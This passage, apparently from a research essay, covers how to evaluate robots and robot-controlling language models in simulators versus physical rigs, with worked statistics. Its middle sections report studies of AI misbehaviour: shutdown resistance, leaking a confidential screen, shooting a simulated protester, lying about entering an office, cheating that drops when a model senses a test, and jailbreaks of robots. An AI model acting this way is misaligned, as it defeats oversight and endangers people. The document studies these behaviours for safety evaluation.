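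Most safety claims need more than a correct ranking. Suppose three policies hit an obstacle in 5%, 10% and 20% of real runs, and in 0.5%, 1% and 2% of simulated ones. Both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0, yet every simulated collision rate is a tenth of the real one. A team could use the simulator to choose the best of the three policies, but not to judge whether that policy is safe enough to use.

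### What a small number of trials can show

According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, most studies test a policy in only about 20 to 40 physical trials. The next table shows how much uncertainty that leaves when a policy succeeds in 90% of them. The intervals use the exact binomial method, which is valid for small samples.

| Successes | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
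|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 36 of 40 | 76% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

If one controller succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 15 of 20, that is weak evidence that the first is better. Two equally good controllers would differ by at least that much about 41% of the time.

Pairing helps because the team can ignore the pairs in which the simulated and physical results agree. Suppose the results disagree in four of 20 pairs, and each time the simulated run succeeded and the physical one failed. If disagreements were equally likely in both directions, all four would still go the same way one time in eight. With six disagreements, all in this direction, the chance would be about 3%, which is reasonable evidence that the simulator overestimates how often the robot succeeds.

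Comparing measured distances usually takes fewer trials than comparing counts of passes. Suppose that in 20 pairs of runs the real arm travels an average of 6 mm further than the simulated one before stopping, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 mm. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is 6 ± 2.09 × 4/√20, or about 4.1 to 7.9 mm.

A safety claim may depend on single runs as well as the average. If the differences between simulated and physical runs roughly follow a bell curve, 95% of future differences should fall between about −2.6 and 14.6 mm. A monitor that stops the simulated arm 15 mm before the boundary would therefore leave the physical arm a margin of about 9 mm on average, but only about 0.4 mm at the upper end of that range.

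When a team sees no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact bound used earlier for the printed decals, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

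| Trials without a failure | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

Thirty clean stops on a rig are therefore compatible with a monitor that fails almost one time in ten.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

SureSim's correction to the simulated average is simple to calculate:

estimate = mean of all simulated runs + mean of (real − simulated) over the pairs

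Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. The team then pairs one real run with one simulated run from each of 40 starts. The policy succeeds in 28 of the real runs (70%) and 34 of the simulated ones (85%), so the real rate is 15 points lower. Subtracting this difference from the 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 75%. This is higher than the 70% from the real runs alone because the 40 starts happened to be harder than average, with a simulated success rate of 85% instead of 90%. The correction works only if the team picks the paired starts at random. If it picks easy ones, the estimated difference will apply only to easy starts.

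The number of robot trials this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the real and simulated results within pairs. If both have the same variance σ², each difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), while a real result alone has a variance of σ². With enough simulated runs, the team therefore needs 2(1 − ρ) times as many robot trials as it would without the simulator. At a correlation of 0.8, it needs 40% as many. At 0.5, the simulator saves no trials, and below 0.5, adding the simulated results makes the estimate less precise.

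*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this loss by using control variates, an older statistical method. The method multiplies the simulated results by a factor β, which shrinks towards zero as the correlation ρ falls. With abundant simulation, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the robot trials alone.

| Correlation within pairs | Trials needed with the simple difference | Trials needed with the best β |
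|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 96 |
| 0 | 200 | 100 |

Each row gives the number of trials needed to match the precision of 100 robot trials without a simulator. The reductions in trials shown for the best β are slightly too high, because the team has to estimate β from the same few pairs.

The correlation between simulated and real results varies widely across experiments. Luo and colleagues estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. The correlation was 0.995, and 138 pairs of real and simulated drives plus 781 further simulated runs gave the same precision as 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, the correlation was 0.07, and the simulator did not reduce the number of real runs needed. Training a model to predict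 the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6%.

SureSim's results were also mixed. It saved over 25% of the robot trials when the correlation was 0.72, and over 20% when it was 0.59. These figures don't match the formula exactly because the variances weren't equal and SureSim used confidence intervals designed for small samples. When one policy was tested only from starts where it usually succeeded, the correlation was −0.05 and SureSim had no advantage.

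A simulator can rank policies correctly even if the outcomes of paired simulated and physical runs are poorly correlated. For example, it may correctly show that one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, but not predict which runs will fail. Such a simulator would do well on SIMPLER's measures without reducing the number of robot trials needed.

A team can first run a small set of pairs to check whether a large simulation is worthwhile, but the result may be inconclusive. If 20 pairs have a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. A correlation near the top of that range would mean a large saving, but one near the bottom would mean a loss with the simple difference.

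Combining the results may not help at all for rare failures. Suppose the arm never enters the forbidden area in 40 real runs or in 10,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate of the failure rate is zero, but the simulator may leave out whatever causes the failure, so the upper bound still comes from the 40 real runs and is about 7%.

### How comparisons go wrong

Parts wear out during long experiments. Javed and colleagues replaced their robot's plastic gears with metal ones after the plastic wore down. In one build, a plastic part connecting the motor to the arm broke. Screws also came loose, and the joystick wore out because the robot's movements were much jerkier than a person's. After they fixed these problems, their robots ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

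Repeating one calibration measurement every morning and evening would catch slower changes, such as a rise in an arm's stopping time from 80 ms to 95 ms over the day.

Results can also differ between copies of the same rig. Javed and colleagues trained agents to play six games on one robot, then tested them on an identically built second robot. The agents did worse on the second robot in every game. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. A gap between a simulator and one rig may therefore come partly from that rig's quirks, and buying a second copy is often better than buying a more expensive first rig.

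People can influence the results without meaning to. Someone who hopes a new controller will win may place the object slightly closer to the gripper before that controller runs. Marking each object's position on the table helps, as does hiding which controller will run next. A different person can score the videos without knowing which controller they show. *RoboDojo* (2026) standardises the hardware, layout, lighting and reset procedure for its physical tests and lets other researchers submit policies remotely, so the people who built a policy needn't be the ones who test it.

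A video of a successful run is weak evidence of reliability without the number of attempts, since a controller that fails half the time has a 97% chance of at least one successful run in five attempts. Discarding runs can be just as misleading. If a controller succeeds in 32 of 40 runs and the team excludes four failures because of "hardware trouble", the success rate rises from 80% to 89%. Some exclusions are legitimate, but the team should write the rule for them before the first run, apply it to successes as well, and report the success rate with and without the excluded runs.

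Finally, a team can tune a simulator until it matches the results it is supposed to predict. A team that can adjust friction, delay, lighting and motor strength can make almost any simulator reproduce 20 trials, but that match is weak evidence that the simulator will predict the next 20. Li, Hsu and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning their simulated arms on existing recordings instead of on the policies' success rates. The SureSim team adjusted its lighting to maximize the policy's performance in simulation, which could make a simulator too optimistic, although the paired correction is meant to remove that kind of bias.

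The correction loses this protection if the team tunes the simulator on the same pairs it uses to measure the difference, because the simulator will then look more accurate on those pairs than it is elsewhere. A team with 60 physical trials could use 20 to calibrate the simulator, freeze its settings, write down a prediction, and then run the other 40.

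## Testing language models that control robots

A language model that controls a robot receives text and images and returns commands. Some safety experiments test which command the model chooses, for example whether it refuses a harmful request or lets somebody switch it off. With identical inputs and settings, the model would choose each command with the same probability on a physical rig as in a simulator. Friction and worn gears affect its choice only if they change those inputs, such as by blurring a photograph or triggering a message that the robot is stuck. The main check before choosing a rig over a simulator is therefore whether the model's inputs would differ.

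How much the model's inputs differ between simulation and hardware depends partly on how much of the robot it controls. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simulated bodies, a robotic arm and a real robot dog, with controls ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. A model that commands motors directly has to deal with delays and slips itself, while one that only chooses instructions such as "go to the kitchen" leaves most of that to other software.

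### A shutdown button on a robot dog

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a physical robot dog as it patrolled a room. The model saw through the dog's camera and issued movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at the next action. After a person pressed the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 trials in simulation.

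The shutdown took effect at the next action, so the model had a chance to respond, which it would not have had if a switch had cut the power at once. The experiment therefore tests the model's choices and provides little evidence about how well a separate emergency stop would work.

Ten trials on a real robot are too few to show that the model resists less often there than in simulation. The 95% confidence interval for the physical rate, calculated by the exact method used earlier for small samples, runs from about 7% to 65%. It contains the entire interval for the simulated rate, about 42% to 62%. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide the 55 cases of resistance between the two groups of trials at least this unevenly about 32% of the time (p ≈ 0.32). The data are therefore compatible with either no difference or a large one.

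If the true physical rate were 30% and the simulated rate were known to be exactly 52%, the team would need about 39 robot trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the 52% is an estimate from 100 simulated trials, the team would need about 64. Running another thousand simulated trials would reduce that to close to 39, and would probably cost less than running 25 more trials on the robot.

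The physical run showed that this model can resist shutdown when it operates with a real camera and a real robot. Three cases are enough to refute the claim that it never does so, which no number of simulated trials could have done. The result probably surprised few people who had seen the simulated rate, but a different result could have changed their minds. If the physical rate were also 52%, the chance of no resistance in ten trials would be less than one in 1,500, so ten trials without resistance would have been strong evidence that something about the physical set-up prevented the behaviour.

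The run doesn't establish how often the behaviour occurs on robots, or why the rate might be lower than in simulation. One possible reason is that the camera doesn't always show the press clearly. Suppose the model resists 52% of the time when it can see the press and never when it can't, and the camera shows the press clearly in only six trials out of ten. The overall rate would then be about 31%, even though the model responds to a visible press as it does in simulation. To check this, a team could save the images from each trial, have a person mark whether the press is visible, and calculate the rate for only the trials where it is.

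### Whether unclear instructions explain the resistance

Palisade had already found shutdown resistance in software. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models worked through a list of maths problems and partway through received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

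The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models resisted shutdown. Thorstad reports that an instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

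Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reply to the early software results, argues that the models were trying to finish their task and had no clear guidance on which instruction took priority. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. It counted any action other than immediately triggering the shutdown as non-compliance, which is stricter than Palisade's measure.

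| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, with at least 500 runs each. A model that cared about its own survival would have had the strongest reason to resist in the fourth condition. The team doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but concludes that this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

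One commenter on the post argued that this misses the main concern, because a model that works out that avoiding shutdown helps with its task has already done the worrying kind of reasoning, even if a clear enough instruction overrides it. A team member replied that the results require only the narrower reasoning that shutdown would interrupt one particular task, not a general tendency to stay running. The commenter saw no important difference, because avoiding shutdown helps with so many tasks. The DeepMind results are evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, but they don't show what a model would do when nobody has anticipated the conflict and written an instruction for it.

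A robot could do little to settle this dispute, because the two explanations differ on how wording and task completion should affect resistance, and a team can vary both in software. The robot dog's patrol was unfinished, as were the earlier models' maths problems, so its resistance fits either explanation. Palisade found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in its simulated robot trials but did not eliminate it. This seems to count against the ambiguity explanation, but the DeepMind team found Palisade's clarified prompts from the maths experiment less effective than its own. The natural next step is to test the DeepMind wording in the simulated patrol and to add a condition in which the person presses the button after the patrol is over.

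Software also makes it easier to run many trials. A thousand runs without resistance put the 95% upper bound on the rate of resistance at about 0.3%, while ten such runs on a robot would put it at about 26%. At ten minutes per trial, a thousand robot trials would take about 167 hours.

A physical run could help test one narrower explanation for the resistance, that the model treats the shutdown as a puzzle. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction to comply, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. With the instruction, that share rose to 89%, but the number of such cases fell from roughly 307 to 142 per thousand runs because far fewer runs were non-compliant. If a physical setting made the puzzle interpretation less common and resistance stayed the same, this explanation would become less likely.

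### A confidential screen

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that controlled a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The models chose actions such as driving a set distance, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map or sending a message. The robot's own software avoided obstacles and planned paths. The six tasks were based on delivering butter in an office, and each model attempted each task five times. The best model completed 40% of its attempts, while three people who controlled the robot through a web interface averaged 95%.

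The team also tested whether pressure would make a model leak information. It let the battery run low, led the model to believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger in return for an image of a laptop screen. The screen showed a document about layoffs, clearly marked confidential. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the image. GPT-5 declined to share pictures or on-screen text, but it told the user where to find the open laptop.

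Sharrock and colleagues say that Claude may not have understood that the information was confidential, so the test doesn't establish that Claude protects secrets in text but gives them away when it controls a robot. Claude's message supports their explanation, because it described the screen as what looked like an email inbox. The test also consists of example conversations, without a success rate or a comparison with a fully charged robot, so it doesn't show whether the low battery made any difference.

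A simulated camera might have given a different result if it had made the laptop's screen easier to read. Suppose a photograph is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 2 m of the office at the laptop's distance. Each pixel then covers 2 mm, so a letter 3 mm high is 1.5 pixels tall and illegible. A heading with letters 15 mm high is 7.5 pixels tall and might be legible. A simulator that rendered the screen sharply would test whether the model keeps a secret it can read, whereas the robot may have tested whether the model could read the screen.

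A team could separate these possibilities without moving the robot again:

1. Give the model the saved photograph and ask what the document is and whether it is confidential.
2. Repeat the original request with the saved photograph in an ordinary chat.
3. Repeat it with a sharp screenshot of the same document.

If the model shares the photograph but refuses to share the screenshot, it probably failed to read the photograph properly. If it shares both, the problem is in how it treats confidential information. The real camera was useful because it produced a realistic photograph, but a person with a phone could have taken a similar one. A moving robot adds something only because the model has to choose where to position it, and a model that chooses badly may never get a readable view.

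The robot was more useful for finding problems that nobody had planned to test. During early development, the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was low, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded with pages of exaggerated text about being trapped in a loop. This incident gave the team the idea for the pressure test. Once the team knew about the fault, a simulator could have reproduced it by returning the same battery readings and error messages. The team couldn't get newer models to respond the same way.

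Stairs caused another unplanned failure. Models drove the robot towards them until the team explained that the robot had wheels. Later, a model tried to warn the team about some stairs, moved closer to photograph them and drove the robot off the edge because it controlled the movement poorly. A text-only test would probably have scored the decision to warn people as safe. A simulation could have revealed the failure, but only if somebody had thought to include both stairs and inaccurate movement.

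### Refusing a task and failing at it

Success rates can also mislead when the safety question is whether a model refuses. In RoboHarm, a test by the evaluation company Robocurve, three AI systems controlled pairs of real robot arms. Each system received each of five hazardous instructions 20 times. One instruction was to stab a doll, identified only as the thing that was not bread. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit safety refusals in the 300 trials, 20 of them by Claude Fable 5.1 on the doll task.

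*GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of 100 tasks and completed 62%. It reports no safety refusals by Astra, while Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) reports two, which matches the total of 22. Many attempts failed because of clumsiness or overheating hardware. A team that scored only the harm done would count those failures as safe behaviour, even though a better arm would have completed the task.

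The third system, MolmoAct2, is a vision-language-action model and can't reply in words. According to ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, it completed only six of its 100 tasks, and the researchers could not tell whether it was avoiding the others or was unable to do them. Testing it on harmless tasks that need the same movements would help distinguish the two. If it failed at those just as often, inability would be the better explanation.

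Running a scenario twenty times only helps estimate how a model responds to one scene and one wording, so RoboHarm still has just five scenarios. Origo notes that the researchers point out this limit. To learn whether Fable 5.1 refuses only when it sees something that looks like a person, a team would need many more scenes, most of which could be photographs.

Robocurve's co-founder, Jay Chooi, contrasts these results with chat, where he says such models consistently refuse harmful requests. That comparison changes two things at once, because the model is controlling a robot and the robot is physical. Tests with a simulated robot can separate the two effects. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text, the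 models were nearly always safe and honest. In the simulator, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't predict how often a household robot would fail. But moving from text to a simulated robot was enough to overturn the conclusion that the models were safe. The researchers attribute much of the problem to models failing to understand their surroundings, which a simulator can test if its images are good enough. A team that went straight from chat tests to a real robot arm could easily attribute a finding to the hardware when a simulated camera view and controls would have been enough to produce it.

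Simulation can also reveal large differences between models. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), five models steered a simulated delivery robot using its camera images. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the way in 21 of 30 runs, while Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. It is unclear whether the models treated the scene as real, and a toy gun in a laboratory might not make it more convincing.

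*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that text prompts alone, written to get round a model's refusals, led a range of physical AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Alt and colleagues argue for using real robots mainly because they expect models to learn to associate simulators with tests. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this argument, since some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

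NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that Anthropic researchers found internal patterns in Claude for ideas such as "fake" and "fictional" during a simulated blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in that scenario, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched those patterns off. This suggests that recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour, although switching off the patterns could also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning.

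*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, which used a software task that gives a model an opportunity to cheat. One sentence was added to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. Fable 5.1's rate may have changed little because the model had already recognised the test, or because recognising it made little difference.

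In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs that test awareness had influenced a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that the company is working on more realistic tests but considers its measures of awareness imperfect.

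None of these experiments compares a simulator with a robot. They support the claim that recognition can change behaviour, but they don't test whether a rig prevents recognition. It is also unclear whether recognition makes behaviour better or worse. It seems to have made Claude and Fable 5.2 behave better, but Gemini's interpretation of the shutdown as a puzzle may have encouraged it to resist. In Palisade's experiment, resistance was no higher on the robot than in the simulator, and may have been lower, so there is no sign that the physical setting exposed behaviour that the simulator had hidden.

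A rig changes only some of the clues that a model could use.

| Possible clue | Does a rig remove it? |
|---|---|
| Images that look computer-generated | Yes, although recorded photographs also do |
| Unnaturally clean sensor readings | Yes, although a calibrated simulator can reduce it |
| Instructions worded like a test | No |
| A convenient dilemma, such as a large labelled shutdown button | No |
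| Props, such as a doll beside a knife | No |

A model that recognises a rendered room has nearly conclusive evidence that it can't hurt anyone, because deployed robots work in real rooms. Better calibration can't fully remove this disadvantage of simulators. Real images are much weaker evidence of deployment, because tests can use them too. Suppose a model starts with a 50% probability that it is in a test, and that real images appear in every deployment and in half of all tests. A real image should then lower the probability of a test to 33%. If a labelled shutdown button appears in 20% of tests and 0.1% of deployments, seeing one as well should raise the probability to 99%.

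A team that wants a convincing test should therefore work on the scene and the instructions before paying for a robot. It could, for example, have a robot do ordinary chores for weeks and include the test as an unremarkable event among them. An office robot like the TurtleBot suits this well because its normal work provides realistic messages, clutter and interruptions.

To measure whether the rig helps, the team can also run the same scene in the simulator and on the rig, with and without a sentence that identifies the scene as a test. If the sentence changes the model's behaviour on the rig but not in the simulator, the model had probably already recognised the simulator. If the sentence changes behaviour on neither platform, the result is as ambiguous as it was with Fable 5.1. An 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Fable 5.2's, a drop from 34% to 7%, would require about 34 trials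 with the sentence and 34 without on each platform. Showing that the effect is larger on one platform than on the other would take more trials. For scenes that need only one or two decisions, the team should also try using photographs from the rig in an otherwise simulated test, since these may remove the same clue at much lower cost.

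## Deciding to stay in software

Software is an easy choice for testing which written command a language model picks, but for many experiments the choice is harder. A team can reasonably leave out the hardware rig in six situations, each with an exception: the claim involves no physical channel, someone has validated the simulator on the channel that matters, the failure is too rare to observe on the rig, the test could injure people or destroy equipment, the rig doesn't resemble the target system, or the experiment needs internal states that hardware can't expose.

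If a hardware rig could add no information, a software result can support the whole claim. If a rig could add information but would be too slow, too dangerous or too unlike the target system, software may still be the better choice, but the team has to make a narrower claim.

### Claims with no physical channel

When a claim doesn't depend on timing, sensing or actuation, a rig adds cost and new sources of error without adding evidence. For example, the motors a program controls don't affect whether it rejects badly formed messages.

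The exception is a claim that depends on a physical channel without mentioning it, and timing is the easiest such channel to miss. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which take images and text, as they steered through a simulated city with moving actors and traffic rules. The models completed 91.3% of tasks when the city was static and 94.1% when it kept moving while they reasoned, but they had 12.3 times as many collisions in the moving city. A team that measured only task completion would have concluded that the delay was harmless. Finding the problem required a simulated clock that kept running, but it did not require a robot.

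### Simulators that someone has already validated

If someone has already compared the simulator with hardware on the relevant channel, a rig would mostly repeat that comparison, but the team should still check what it covered. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 of them reported measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

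The exception is a test outside the validated conditions, and even a small change to a test may take it outside them. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small camera car with a simulated copy. The simulated turning radius was 0.16 m too small on right turns, where the real radius was 1.14 m, and 0.81 m too small on left turns, where the real radius was 1.79 m. The team thinks the copy was probably calibrated on right turns. A simulated collision test in which the car swerved left would therefore have greatly overstated how sharply the real car could turn.

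The same team ran two driving systems in simulation, on the real car, and in two setups that combined simulation with the real car. One system was a single neural network that steered from camera images. The other was modular, with separate programs for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and steering. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data | Fully real |
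|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator would have led the team to reject a network that coped with the hard course and to accept a modular system that failed half the time. Eight runs of each kind are weak evidence by themselves (p ≈ 0.08 for the modular system, by Fisher's exact test). But when the team replaced the modular system's obstacle detection with exact positions, the system completed all eight real runs, so its perception was very likely the cause, which better data on the car's steering would not have revealed.

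### Failures too rare for the rig

Suppose a team wants to show that a stop mechanism fails less than once in 10,000 uses. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At three minutes each, the trials would take 1,500 hours, or more than 37 weeks of full-time work. Paying someone $40 an hour to attend them would cost $60,000, not counting repairs.

The team could also do all this with a good mechanism and still not get its result. If the true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the team would have only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. After a single failure, it would need about 47,400 trials in total to support the same claim.

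A simulator running 1,000 copies of the robot at normal speed would finish 30,000 three-minute trials in an hour and a half. But Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that repeating a simulation doesn't remove errors in the model. If the simulator doesn't model loose connectors, more runs will give no information about them.

The exception is a rare failure with a known trigger that the team can produce on demand. Suppose the stop mechanism can fail only when the network stalls, which happens in one run out of 1,000. For the overall failure rate to stay below 1 in 10,000, the mechanism has to fail in fewer than one in ten stalls. If the team causes a stall in every trial, 30 trials without a failure are enough. That takes an hour and a half on the rig instead of 1,500 hours.

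This shortcut works only if the artificial stalls resemble natural ones, there is no other important cause of failure, and the team knows how often stalls occur. The team can measure the stall rate by logging the network unattended for a few weeks. If it has 95% upper bounds on both the stall rate and the failure rate during stalls, their product is an upper bound on the overall failure rate with at least 90% confidence.

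### Tests that could hurt someone

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, says that it is neither ethical nor legal to systematically test situations in which a robot may harm people or damage infrastructure, including deliberately running a robot at the edge of instability. This rules out physical versions of many of the most important tests.

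They don't regard simulation as a full replacement. They say that safety guarantees from virtual tests often fail to transfer because rare disasters often arise from perception, control and contact acting together, which current simulators represent poorly. In another survey, *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view. They point out that simulators commonly assume idealised sensing, timing and contact, as well as episodes that reset completely.

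That assumption is easy to overlook. When a simulated kitchen robot drops a pan of hot oil, the next episode starts with a clean floor. Feng and colleagues warn that a benchmark can overstate a robot's ability to recover if it counts such resets as recoveries or leaves out lasting damage.

It is harder to say how often simulated safety measures mislead. The small camera car's simulator was wrong about both systems on the hard course, while Deng and Yang's arm controller behaved almost the same on hardware as in simulation. Simulated measures seem to mislead often in tests that depend on perception or contact, but less often for a well-modelled arm following a path.

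A dangerous test can still move to hardware if the team can remove most of the energy and keep the mechanism being tested. A 50 kg delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1 kg car at 0.5 m/s has 0.125 joules, or about 1/450 as much. The car can hit a foam figure repeatedly, and it may reproduce a fault such as a lost message leaving the motors running, with nobody at risk. It can't show how badly the robot would injure a child, because the injury depends on the energy the team removed. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting observed consequences separately from projected worst cases, which would prevent a harmless bump on a rig from being taken as a measure of the harm a heavier robot could do.

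### Rigs that don't resemble the target system

A physical result from a machine unlike the one it is meant to represent can be worse than a simulated result if people trust it more. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues say that a physical test on a scaled-down vehicle does not by itself show that the result applies to a full-size one. Li, Zheng and colleagues report that vulnerabilities found on one kind of robot often fail to transfer to another because robots differ so much in movements, sensors and tasks.

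The exception is a rig that includes the hardware the claim is about, such as a toy car carrying the target system's camera and computer.

A dissimilar rig can also test the team's modelling. The team builds a simulator of the rig by the same procedure it used for the target system, then compares the simulator's predictions with the rig's actual behaviour. If the predictions are poor, the team has a good reason to distrust its simulator of the target system too. Good predictions are less informative, since the target system may have effects that the rig lacks.

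### Experiments that need hidden states

Researchers have good reason to stay in software if their experiment needs contact forces that a low-cost robot arm can't measure, or an exact replay of a collision with one thing changed.

However, simulators are not automatically repeatable. *RoboBugBench* (2026), which uses simulation to grade automatic repairs to robot navigation software, reports that about 40% of verdicts flipped between nominally identical runs. Runs were labeled with random seeds, but the simulation did not use the seeds, and small differences in scheduling and physics timing were enough to change results. A team that wants to replay a collision should first check that repeating an ordinary run gives the same result.

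The exception is the controller's own hidden state. A neural network's internal activity can be read from the computer that runs it, whether that computer is connected to a robot or a simulator. A simulated contact force also isn't a measurement of a real one, so a claim about how hard the real arm presses requires a force sensor, however detailed the simulator's log is.

### Measuring once and then simulating

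A compromise between pure simulation and a full set of physical trials is to measure delays and noise on hardware once, then run the experiment in a simulator calibrated to those measurements. This is usually the best use of a small hardware budget when a claim depends on one or two well-understood effects.

It still misses anything the team didn't measure, such as the camera car's left turns or differences in sensing that steering measurements would not have shown.

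A calibrated simulator can also combine measured effects wrongly. In dim light, a camera's pictures are noisier, and they also arrive later if automatic exposure makes the camera gather light for longer. Suppose delay and noise are both severe in 5% of pictures, always together. A simulator that draws them independently will make both severe in only 0.25% of pictures. Its average delay and average noise will be correct, but it could still miss most of the collisions.

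Feedback causes a further problem because the team measures along the paths the robot followed that day, and a controller under test may steer it elsewhere, such as closer to a shiny wall or into a sharper turn. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues also note that a small timing error can change a test's result near a braking threshold, while a visible difference in image quality may not affect the result. The team should therefore save some physical trials for cases that the simulator puts close to the limit.

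Mixing real sensor data with virtual obstacles reduces the sensing problem. In the camera car experiments, this method reproduced the real number of failures on every course, while driving the real car with simulated sensors did not. But the method needs a moving car and accurate tracking, which the experiments got from a professional motion-capture system that most low-cost rigs don't have.

### An ordered procedure

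The questions below start with those that cost least to answer.

1. Would any result from the rig change the decision? The value calculation for the earlier delivery robot can settle this, even with rough numbers. If no result would, stay in software.
2. Does the claim depend on timing, sensing or actuation? If not, stay in software. If it depends only on computing time, keep the simulated clock running and use delays measured on the target system's computer.
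3. Has someone validated the simulator on that channel, under the conditions in the claim? If so, stay in software. If a few component measurements would be enough to calibrate it, make them, and go on only if the result is close to the limit or an unmeasured effect could change it.
4. Does the rig share the part of the target system that the claim depends on? If not, move that part onto the rig or stay in software with a narrower claim.
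5. Could the test hurt someone or destroy something expensive? If so, reduce the energy. If that removes the effect of interest, stay in software with a narrower claim.
6. Can the rig give enough trials and record what the team needs? If not, produce the trigger on demand, or use a few physical trials to check a large simulation.
7. If the experiment gets this far, run it on the rig.

A team that stops at the second question loses no scientific information by staying in software, but a team that stops at the fifth still has an untested physical risk and should describe that risk in its report.

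### Reward hacking in a gridworld

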